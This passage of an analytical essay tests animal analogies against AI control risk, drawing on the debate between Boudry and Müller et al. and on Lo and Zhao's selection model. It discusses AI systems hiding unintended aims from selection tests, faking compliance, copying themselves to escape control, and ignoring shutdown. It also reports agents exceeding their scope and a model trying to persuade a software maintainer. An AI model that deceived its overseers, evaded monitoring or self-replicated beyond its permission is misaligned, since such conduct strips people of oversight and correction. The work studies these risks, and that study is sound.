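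I think these points about how well people can aim the process weaken the contraception example, but they don't remove premise 1. The experimenters who trained the CoinRun agent chose its environment, rewarded exactly what they wanted and used gradient descent, and it still learned to run to the right. They could see this and change the training levels, whereas nobody was watching our ancestors to correct them when contraception arrived.

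Dogs are also reassuring partly because they have so little power. They want food, company and attention, and they can mostly get these only by pleasing their owners. A far more intelligent creature with the same wants might prefer to arrange for owners who provide these things more readily.

### Dogs bred to attack

Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs for aggression, and such dogs can endanger even their owners. An army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them in the same technical sense. But a dog that attacks on command does what its breeder wanted, so these cases mainly involve misuse.

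The comparison with domesticated animals is relevant to a careful developer when other people continue selecting the system's traits. Müller and colleagues object that even if a company selects for docility, platforms that use its system may select for engagement, and attackers may select for offensive skill. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval breeders produced dog breeds without any central plan, and that harm from such selection would still come from human purposes. He is right about the source of the harm, but a developer who wants a safe system may be only one of several parties selecting its traits.

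### Side effects and hidden traits

Darwin wrote that a human breeder can act "only on external and visible characters". Müller and colleagues make the same complaint about AI, saying that people will inevitably have to judge increasingly complex systems from the outside. Boudry accepts this but answers that all breeding was like that until recently, and that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing about genetics.

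His answer shows that people can select successfully without understanding the mechanism, but not that they can always do so safely. As a counterexample, Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. A breeder can recover from that because a poisonous potato makes a few people ill and she stops growing it. Selecting without understanding the mechanism works less well if the hidden trait appears late or does serious damage when it first appears.

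AI training already produces side effects that resemble the foxes' ears. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and got a model that praised Nazis. Chen and colleagues reported ten methods for reducing alignment failures, and all ten also made models worse at following instructions. A test revealed the second side effect, and developers have better tools for finding such effects than breeders had. They can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions and examine its internal activity, but they still have to think of what to look for.

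A trait can also persist because selection never fully acted on it. In *Taming AI*, a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) gives the example of a well-trained dog that reliably follows commands until it sees a squirrel. He adds that a model trained on human feedback learns an approximation of what people appear to prefer. He proposes adding constraints that do not depend on the training, such as a lead for the dog.

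### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolving AI* (Müller et al., 2026) objects to the comparison with domestication mainly because no breeder has ever produced an animal more intelligent than the breeder. A figure from the paper, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts farmers, who selected animals for traits that did not affect human control, with developers, who select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control.

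This description of breeding is not quite right, because breeders have often selected for docility, which makes an animal easier to control. The same press release says that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. The contrast is still fair, because developers want AI systems to be intelligent as well as docile, and intelligence could help a system evade their control in a way that better milk never helped a cow evade a farmer's.

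Selecting for two traits at once also weakens selection for each. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and a breeder keeps the top 10% of a large population. If she selects only for tameness, the chosen parents will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If she ranks animals on the sum of tameness and an unrelated trait that she values equally, they will average only about 1.24 on tameness. AI developers also have limited time and money to divide between making systems capable and making them docile, and the problem is worse if the two traits conflict. The breeding figures don't apply to AI training, however, because gradient descent does not have to discard 90% of a population.

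Boudry replies that greater cognitive capacity doesn't bring a desire to escape. People have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

According to the press release, selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. The chess computers are decent evidence against the claim about likelihood, at least for narrow systems. They provide very little evidence about ability, because skill at chess doesn't help a system deceive an engineer, while skill at programming and predicting people might. Boudry also leaves out instrumental convergence, which he considers weak and speculative. It would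 give a system reason to escape control even if it had no inherent desire to do so.

### A system that knows it is under selection

Belyaev's team tested foxes with a gloved hand and did not breed from those that showed fear of people. The foxes did not know what the test was for, so they had no reason to hide their fear. An AI system with situational awareness might work out that people are selecting for docility. If it had an aim they would select against, it would have a reason to act docile, and their test would no longer measure whether it was.

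Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 have an unintended aim. Half of those 100 understand the test and hide their aim, and the test catches the other 50. The developer discards those 50 and keeps 950, so selection lowers the share with an unintended aim from 10% to about 5.3%. But the 50 remaining systems with an unintended aim all hide it, so running the same test again will catch none of them. Training has a similar limitation, because there is nothing to correct in a system that already behaves perfectly whenever somebody scores it.

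#### Is the objection circular?

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with situational awareness would try to subvert its own domestication. But they reply that a system has no motive to deceive its breeders unless it is already selfish, so the objection risks assuming the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a properly Darwinian explanation would require the deception to continue over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever managing to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

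The reply succeeds against anyone who uses situational awareness to explain where selfishness comes from. Arvan's argument about hidden goals had the same gap. But premise 1 supplies the missing explanation without mentioning selfishness. The dashboard agent, for example, got its unintended aim from its training. If it later understands that its engineers would retrain it on discovering this aim, it has a reason to appear to care about working servers. This can happen even if the agent didn't value its own survival at the start, and it doesn't require a long series of generations.

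So the objection is not circular if premise 1 is true, but it is at least as uncertain as premise 1. It also depends on the agent caring about what happens after the test, as premise 3 requires. Boudry and Friederich say that their argument, which answers a claim about natural selection, doesn't rule out catastrophic deception of this non-Darwinian kind.

In his later essays, Boudry goes further and doubts that current models deceive anyone. He argues that they have no interests for deception to serve, and that they produce deceptive text because they continue stories, in which people deceive each other. This may be correct, but it is little help to whoever selects the models, because a model playing a character who behaves well only under observation will pass the same tests as a model that is really scheming. Boudry grants that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

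He also expects deception to be a disadvantage, because companies retrain models that show it and select against it in later releases. That should reduce the deception that companies detect. But the success of Belyaev's fox experiment is not evidence about the deception they miss, because the foxes could not have evolved to fool his team by understanding its purpose.

### Bounded alignment

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, a computer scientist at the University of Cincinnati, claims that we should expect no more alignment from artificial general intelligence than from well-behaved people and trained animals. Under this standard, which he calls bounded alignment, the system's behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone it affects.

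Minai argues that usefulness and safety conflict. A safe agent would be obedient, honest and transparent, but a useful one, even a robot waiter, needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, since nobody can specify in advance everything it will face. These abilities would also let it disobey and deceive, and later learning could erase its initial good behaviour. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

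The conclusion is too strong for the argument. A surgeon has the skill to kill her patients but can still be committed to saving them, and an AI system could likewise be able to deceive without being disposed to. I think Minai does establish that we cannot make a generally useful agent safe just by leaving out the abilities it would need to do harm. Its safety then has to come from its aims or from outside limits. Minai has little faith in outside limits, and calls kill switches for such agents counterproductive and futile.

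Minai also criticises developers for first training a "wild" model on enormous amounts of data and then trying to civilise it, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values from the beginning, in stages, much as owners house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes too complicated. The explanation that emergent misalignment comes from characters learned in pretraining gives his argument some support, because it implies that later training leaves the bad characters in place.

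His other, riskier proposal is for developers to make AI systems more like animals in their architecture and drives, so that people and machines can understand each other better. But he also lists self-preservation among the basic drives of any generally intelligent agent. A developer who followed this advice might get a system that is easier to understand but has a stronger reason to resist being switched off.

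Bounded alignment is a reasonable standard for dogs, because a dog that misbehaves can bite only those near it. If a company ran a million copies of an AI agent, each taking 100 actions a day, and 99.9999% of the actions were acceptable, there would still be about 100 unacceptable actions every day. Whether people could tolerate that depends on how much harm a single action can do.

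## What happens if humans stop controlling which AI systems are copied

Dogs are safe to live with partly because people keep dangerous ones from breeding. According to an article on the website Human Progress, owners usually put down a dog that attacks somebody, or at least don't let it breed. When dogs escape and become feral, people no longer choose which ones breed, and the dogs that are best at surviving without an owner leave the most puppies.

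Going feral doesn't undo a domesticated animal's breeding. A reader commenting on an essay by Boudry observed that wolves are wild rather than feral, because people never bred them, and that feral dogs still wag slightly curled tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An AI system that escaped would also start with whatever traits its training had given it.

An escaped AI system would start a feral population, one that reproduces outside human control, only if it made further copies that nobody approved and those copies differed in ways that affected how many copies they made in turn. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running on machines around the world, and 10 of them have a fault that makes them ignore the command to shut down. When the developer sends the command, the other 990 stop. If the remaining 10 double in number every week and pass on the fault, after seven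 weeks there will be 1,280 copies that ignore the command.

These copies ignore the command because of a fault, not to protect a goal, so they aren't resisting correction in the strict sense. But the developer has still lost control of them. Selection among copies could therefore make systems harder to control than their developers intended, even if premise 3, about a system's reasons to resist, were false.

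### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, none of which requires genes or life. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others.

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers produce many different systems, they carry designs and data over from old systems to new ones, and the more competitive systems spread further. He argued that the systems that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning that they further their own propagation at the expense of others, whether or not they feel anything. Competing companies and armies have reason to hand more work to AI agents, and he expected agents that deceive and gain power to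 do well under that pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Boudry and Friederich quote, similarly predicted that if people program advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first.

Boudry and Friederich answer that ordinary breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dairy cows vary, calves resemble their parents, and farmers let some cows have more calves than others. Cows have not become selfish as a result, so the three conditions can't be enough to predict selfishness. Whether selection produces selfishness depends on who or what does the selecting. But Hendrycks also relies on a claim about competition, which needs a separate answer.

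#### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich describe the difference between breeding and wild evolution using philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space". Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each process in this space according to several dimensions, such as how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits and how far an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. Processes near one corner are the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, and others meet only the minimum conditions.

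Boudry and Friederich argue that a process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. When bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, the mutations are random and nobody chooses the survivors. A dog breeder also has to wait for random mutations, but she chooses which dogs reproduce. AI developers design many of the variations as well as choosing among them, so their work is even less Darwinian.

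Human control over which AI systems are copied is better described as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question, because an industry can give it up gradually. If a company lets its AI systems propose, test and release the next version, human foresight contributes less at each step, even though nobody has let a system escape.

However, a process's distance from Darwinian evolution doesn't measure how safe it is. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might predict what it needs to do to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. That process would also be far from Darwinian evolution because intelligence would direct it, but the intelligence would be the model's rather than a human's.

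#### Does competition favour selfish systems?

Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI. Companies compete to please customers and satisfy regulators, who both want obedient, helpful systems. Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, partly because competition to release new models gives companies a reason to build better alignment tools.

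Aviation supports this view. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but commercial flying has become extremely safe because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Nuclear energy shows that societies can also hold back a technology of great commercial value. Boudry thinks they held it back far too much, and blames this for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution.

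Both cases depend on people finding out what went wrong. Plane crashes are widely reported, investigators look for the cause, and the regulator knows where the other aircraft of that type are. But Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its models' intrusions in 2026. A market can select for safety only as far as customers and regulators can observe it. Grounding a fleet also ends the problem, because aircraft can't make more aircraft. An AI system that could copy itself might remain on machines that nobody had checked.

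### The exchange in *PNAS*

On 20 April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published "Evolvable AI" by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They contrast a breeder scenario, in which people stay in charge of selection, with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. This contrast is similar to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

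Müller and colleagues give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. It is an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody defines what counts as success. Over many generations, parasites appeared that exploited other programs, followed by parasites of those parasites. The programs were extremely simple, which supports their claim that a replicator needn't be intelligent to be harmful. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives another example, the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The centre adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some that people need.

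Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce selects most strongly for traits that defeat it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want human control over this reproduction to be centralised and complete.

Boudry replied in a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", a condensed version of his essay. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is. He argued that people still choose the tests and decide which systems to keep, even in the most experimental breeding methods. He also objected to their question about whether a "Wuhan moment" is approaching, because the lineage of the COVID-19 virus had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have been under human control for their whole history.

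On 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry had misread the Wuhan comparison, which was about regulating a known danger before it causes a catastrophe. Boudry later wrote that he doubted scientists had known every route by which a new virus might arise. He added that people will find it just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

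#### Where they still disagree

Both sides accept that blind selection among self-copying systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems. They disagree about how much risk there is before such selection begins, what precautions are needed, and how bad an escape would be.

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding, where humans choose which systems are copied, can go wrong. They say rare catastrophic failures are hard to test for when developers can judge a system only from the outside, and that making a system more useful can make it less controllable. Boudry grants that judging systems from the outside carries some risk, but doesn't think it sets AI apart from earlier breeding. Müller and colleagues also think AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that deception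 in biology serves the deceiver's own survival or reproduction, whereas deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future propagation.

That last claim is doubtful, because Boudry himself expects companies to select against the deception they detect. If so, a model whose deception went unnoticed would have a better chance of release, and of passing on its data or weights, than one that got caught. This provides the link between deception and propagation that Boudry says is missing, though it doesn't show that any present model deceives people for its own benefit.

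Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that we should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could bring about the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can lead to deaths. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more of them. But he notes that Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle, makes an exception for catastrophic, irreversible risks.

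The rule that Müller and colleagues propose seems too strong, because it would let the most pessimistic expert decide every question, however unlikely the outcome they feared. The disagreement over this rule hardly matters for a ban on releasing self-copying agents, since a ban would have few drawbacks and Boudry wants one anyway. It matters more for complete central control over copying, which would probably mean ending the free release of models that anyone can download and modify.

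Szathmáry and Boudry disagree most about what would follow an escape. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans. Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through deliberate release, and would be very hard to eradicate completely. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey.

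The comparison with parasites is reassuring only if feral AI systems would need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but an AI system that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines could survive without people.

### A model of dependence

Lo and Zhao (2026) model this question about dependence mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They start from Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would need their help. But if people help every AI system equally, a system gains no advantage over its rivals by being kind.

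Lo and Zhao consider a lineage of AI copies that share the same weights or training recipe. In each cycle of training and use, a copy can either use a fraction *c* of its copying resources to help people or use them all to make more copies. Each cycle also has a probability *p* of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, after which its copies need restoring.

If people restore only the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance. A lineage in which no copy helps will grow fastest in good times but die out at the first failure. A lineage in which every copy helps may grow more slowly than it needs to. When there are no other rewards and the lineage can't restore itself, natural selection favours one in which a share *p*/*c* of the copies help (or all of them, if *p* is greater than *c*), where *p* is the chance of failure and *c* is the fraction by which helping reduces a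 copy's growth. If the chance of failure is 5% and helping reduces growth by 10%, that share is half.

The insurance is worth less if people are bad at telling which copies helped. With the same 5% and 10%, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that selection favours helping only if people restore helpful copies with a probability above about 74% and other copies with a probability below about 26%. The insurance is also worth less if the lineage can restore itself. Even if people never make a mistake, selection stops favouring any helping once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 53% of people's capacity to restore it.

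Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, an AI population that can't restore itself can't wipe out humanity, because once too few people are left to restore it, each failure reduces its numbers. An AI population that can restore itself and grow without people doesn't have this limit. In one set of 1,000 simulations of such a population, all with the same starting point, human and AI growth came to reinforce each other in 52%. The timing of early failures could determine whether people flourished or declined.

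#### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

While people still control which systems get copied, they can also punish bad behaviour directly, for example by withholding computing power. Lo and Zhao show that this can fail if the penalty is too weak or too strong. To do so, they simplify the model by leaving out failures and rewards, and compare four types of AI system. A *self-directed* type doesn't help people and accepts the risk of punishment. A *compliant* type helps people, a *display* type only appears to help, and an *escape* type copies itself through channels people don't control.

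The calculation uses these symbols:

- *m* is the number of new copies that one copy would make per cycle if it had no costs and no penalty.
- *π* is the penalty, the fraction of those new copies that people prevent when they judge a system to be self-directed.
- *ε* is the probability that they judge a system wrongly.
- *c*, *c*<sub>D</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub> are the costs of compliance, display and escape, as fractions of the copies a system could otherwise make.

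The table shows each type's growth per cycle, followed by its value as a fraction of *m* under three penalties. It uses Lo and Zhao's example, in which compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15%, and escape by 20%, and people misjudge 10% of systems.

| Type | New copies per cycle | *π* = 0.1 | *π* = 0.3 | *π* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | *m*[1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*] | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
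| Compliant | *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | *m*(1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>) | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | *m*(1 − *c*<sub>E</sub>) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The lower bound on the penalty is the value at which compliant and self-directed systems grow at the same rate. Helping always slows a compliant system's growth, so it grows faster than a self-directed system only if punishment slows the self-directed system more. Mistakes narrow the difference in punishment, because people let some self-directed systems off and punish some compliant ones. The lower bound is *c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*), which in the example is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123.

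The penalty has an upper bound because compliant systems are sometimes punished by mistake, and their expected loss grows with the penalty. Systems that fake compliance (display) or leave (escape) lose a fixed amount of growth but avoid the penalty, so they do better than compliant systems once the penalty is high enough. The bound is the penalty at which compliance and the better alternative grow equally fast. If display reduces growth less than escape does, the bound is (*c*<sub>D</sub> − *c*)/[*ε*(1 − *c*)], which in the example is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. Genuine compliance therefore wins only if the penalty lies between about 12% and 56%.

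This range of workable penalties widens when people judge systems more accurately. If they misjudge only 5% of systems, the upper bound is 1.11, which exceeds the largest possible penalty, so no penalty is too harsh. If they misjudge 30%, the lower bound rises to 0.233 and the upper bound falls to 0.185, so no penalty works. Nor can any penalty make compliance the best strategy if faking it takes no more effort than complying, and developers can't assume that faking will stay harder as systems become more capable.

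The example qualifies the warning by Müller and colleagues that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape. Control is imperfect at every penalty in the example, but moderate penalties still favour systems that really comply. Whether the warning is right depends on how often people make mistakes and how much a system loses by evading control.

#### After control ends

Good behaviour established through penalties can disappear once the penalties stop. Suppose helping reduces a system's copying rate by 5% per cycle, failures are rare, and people support every AI system equally. After 50 cycles, which might take a human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems will have fallen to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The loss is much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems. In three simulations where they did, at least 87% of behaviour was still helpful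 after 50 cycles, although the long-run figures were between 20% and 48%. An AI population could seem friendly for a long time after selection had turned against friendliness.

Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions and that nobody can yet reliably estimate the quantities in them. When they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, selection favoured enough helping for humans to survive in only 2.4% of them. Relaxing four of their assumptions together raised this to 99.7%, so the result depends largely on the assumptions. The AI systems in their model also don't reason about their situation, whereas a capable system might work out how people were judging it.

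### How close present systems are to copying themselves

Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the danger is near. In a 2025 study, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and in a 2026 study, language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. Present systems can therefore sometimes copy themselves, but Müller and colleagues don't report how often they succeed. They acknowledge that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution, and neither they nor Boudry report an AI population that sustains itself outside human control.

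Even a high success rate in a test of self-copying wouldn't show that a population of AI systems could sustain itself. Each copy would have to make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody deleted it. If half of all attempts succeed and each copy has time for three, it makes 1.5 copies on average, and 100 copies become nearly 5,800 after ten rounds. If defenders delete copies so quickly that each has time for only one attempt, it makes half a copy on average, and the population almost certainly dies out. The most capable models also need expensive, specialised hardware, so they could run undetected in far fewer places than a computer virus.

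Copying also isn't enough for evolution, since identical copies give selection nothing to work on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that *PNAS* published eight days after the reply, propose checking a system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other components persist from one instance to the next.
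- Something makes these components vary, such as further training or rewriting by the system itself.
- Rewards, popularity or the ability to evade removal affect which variants survive.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as the web or rented computers.

Some current systems already have several of the features Rana and Singh list. They cite an agent that revised its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. It had a source of variation and a way to preserve changes, but that didn't make it a self-copying population. Their list applies to the whole system, including its tools and stored notes, not only to the model.

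Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, make every variant revocable, and forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They call for measurable thresholds but don't attach a number to any of these rules. Regulators could use, for example, the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces, which testers could estimate in an isolated network while defenders try to remove the copies.

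## Where the animal comparisons break down

### What makes an argument from analogy good

The comparisons to caged, tamed, domesticated and feral animals are all arguments from analogy. In each, the premises are something people know about animals and some ways AI systems resemble those animals, and the conclusion is that they are alike in some further way.

Arguments of this kind can be very good. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a new compound with a structure similar to morphine's, made mice curl their tails into an S. Researchers had seen that only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain, and it did.

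Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of scientists who cited microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes to argue that there might be life on Mars. Mars today is more like those lakes than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes better support the case for life on Mars in that warmer period, even though the planet was less like the lakes then.

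The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test for analogies in 1966. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the new case. The new case also must not be known to lack an essential property or cause. For example, physicists once compared heat to a flowing fluid, but Hesse thought this comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

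Paul Bartha's later version doesn't require a known cause, but it does require a clear connection in the familiar case and no critical difference in the new one. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. A tiger's inability to speak matters if the conclusion is about whether it could persuade somebody to open its cage, but not if it's about whether the cage is strong enough.

| Comparison | What AI systems share with the animals | What differs | Premise it bears on |
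|---|---|---|---|
| Caged | People limit what the captive can reach, and may misjudge one of its skills | Caged animals are less intelligent than their keepers | 2 and 4 |
| Tamed | The record of good behaviour comes from fewer situations than those ahead | Apes have instincts that nobody chose; developers can rerun and retrain a model | 1 |
| Domesticated | People select for docility by watching behaviour | The animals don't know what the breeder is testing for; developers also select for intelligence | 1 and 3 |
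| Feral | Individuals that multiply without people's approval can pass on whatever helps them spread | Nobody has reported a self-sustaining AI population; AI systems need computers and power | 4, and a way to lose control even if 3 is false |

The comparison with caged animals supports the conclusion that developers can fail to think of everything a model might do, just as zookeepers failed to with the orangutan Fu Manchu. But it doesn't show that a good enough enclosure would hold a system more intelligent than its keepers, since zoo enclosures work partly because the keepers are more intelligent than the animals.

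Travis's attack is a fair warning that a long record of good behaviour may not cover the situation that matters. Language models have no adolescence, which would weaken a claim that maturing will make AI systems turn on people, as it does apes, but doesn't weaken this warning.

The success of animal breeding carries over to AI only if a system's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour elsewhere, which it isn't if the system is hiding an aim. The comparison with feral animals depends least on AI resembling animals, because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require genes or life. Its weakness is that AI systems don't yet meet all of those conditions without people's help.

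### Advantages that no animal keeper has

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that people routinely raise children and train pets, even though both tasks look much harder than training a friendly AI system. A dog's owner can only reward or scold it, while a developer can read every number inside a model and use gradient descent to calculate how to change them. The developer also chooses the training data, and can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, resetting it each time so that it can't adapt to the experiment. No such test was possible with Travis the chimpanzee, to find out whether he would have attacked without the toy.

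These advantages are real, and critics of the essay mostly accept them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that scientists can't measure all of a mouse's neurons in real time, let alone run gradient descent on them.

But rewards and scolding work well on children and pets partly because children and pets already want roughly the right things, which the comparison with AI leaves out. Byrnes thinks that people mostly turn out kind because evolution gave them drives such as compassion and a wish to fit in. He finds crediting parents for this almost as absurd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. Dogs have a similar head start because people have bred them for thousands of years. A language model might get one from pretraining on human text, but the success of dog training is no evidence that it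 does.

#### What "white box" means

Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes", and much of the dispute was about what this implies. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply, says there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Byrnes illustrates the gap with an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in unusually thin air. Its designers could probably explain this quickly, but a satisfactory explanation of why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades.

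Pope responded under *Quick takes* that the essay's point had almost nothing to do with understanding. He claimed that adjusting a system's internal values directly controls it better than working from outside, even if the person doing so has no idea how the system works.

Pope is right about behaviour that developers can score. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that reduced ten known alignment failures. An aim that never affects the score is a harder case. Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would remove even a secret murder plot, because the circuits that hold it could improve the model's performance instead.

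Gradient descent would probably remove a plot that does nothing during training, but a plot can also improve the system's performance. A system that plans to win its developers' trust and misuse it later has a reason to do every training task as well as it can. Because this planning raises its score, gradient descent wouldn't select against it.

#### Whether the advantages will last

Byrnes mainly objects that the essay uses today's language models as its guide to future AI. He finds many of its optimistic claims plausible for systems trained in much the same way, though he also finds some pessimistic accounts plausible. But he expects the most powerful systems to be more like brains, which change permanently as they work on a problem. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly, leaving every earlier experiment on it open to question.

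In a comment on the post, Belrose denied that her case depends on language models. She wrote that developers could let a system learn during their experiments and see what happened, and could still cut its reasoning short or return it to an earlier state. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, added that if somebody had studied his mind and behaviour closely for a year, their predictions about him wouldn't become worthless when he read the paper. Byrnes answered that the relevant change is the kind that happens over years. He expects companies to want general-purpose systems that work out each new job as they go, and these would never stop learning.

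Current agents fall somewhere between these two pictures. Their internal values usually stay fixed, but they take in notes, search results and messages. One of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face continued with an action it had recognized as out of scope, and wrote that it did so because its peers were doing it. A developer who tested that agent alone might never have seen this behavior.

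The July incidents also showed that developers don't always use the control they could have. Belrose and Pope write that developers have full control over what an AI system perceives. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated, but they weren't, and Anthropic told its models they had no internet access when they did.

*Quick takes* argues that staged situations are unlikely to fool a capable system for long, because the system has many ways to tell a simulation from the real world. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

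#### Using each generation to control the next

Belrose and Pope expect control to extend to superhuman AI, because each generation of controllable systems can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, agreed that this would work if each generation could make the next one reliably share its aims. He thought it might fail if all the older systems could do was monitor the newer ones well enough to prevent a catastrophe. In his counterexample, every system smarter than humans has hidden aims and turns on people once its work becomes too hard for them to oversee.

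Even a small chance of failure at each handover adds up over many generations. If each of 20 handovers has a 99% chance of preserving the right aims, and nobody repairs any failures, the chance that all 20 succeed is about 82%. With a 95% chance at each handover, it is about 36%. Developers would presumably repair some failures, but only the ones they noticed.

### How much developers can see in 2026

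Byrnes guessed that explaining a model's choice of word might take decades, but Sotala expected researchers to have fairly rigorous methods for such questions in less than a decade. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which partly supports Sotala's view. They developed a technique, the Jacobian lens, for finding patterns of internal activity that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They call these patterns the J-space.

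If the pattern for "France" is active, for instance, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. According to Anthropic, the patterns help produce the model's performance on such tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

Reading a model's J-space reveals far more than any zookeeper can learn about what an ape is planning. A model that silently worked out how to avoid retraining would probably need several steps of deliberate reasoning, and some might appear in the J-space. But Anthropic reports that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, so a habit of cheating that needed no deliberation might not appear there at all.

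Developers also read the reasoning that models write out before they act, but this check seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This is a serious loss because some of the best evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions in July came from what they wrote down.

### Advantages that no captive animal has

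An AI system that can use language can try to persuade its keepers, which a tiger can't do. Where Fu Manchu needed a piece of wire to open a door, such a system might get somebody to open it. Mythos 5 tried something similar on the maintainer of a software project, without success.

The danger ended when the police shot Travis the chimpanzee, but stopping one copy of an AI agent does not stop the others. Copying can also help developers, because a repair that works on one copy will work on all of them, provided the developers know where they all are.

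A fast system also leaves people less time to react. AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before a security alert led the institute to stop them. A system that worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei expects of powerful AI, would do one to ten months of human work in three days.

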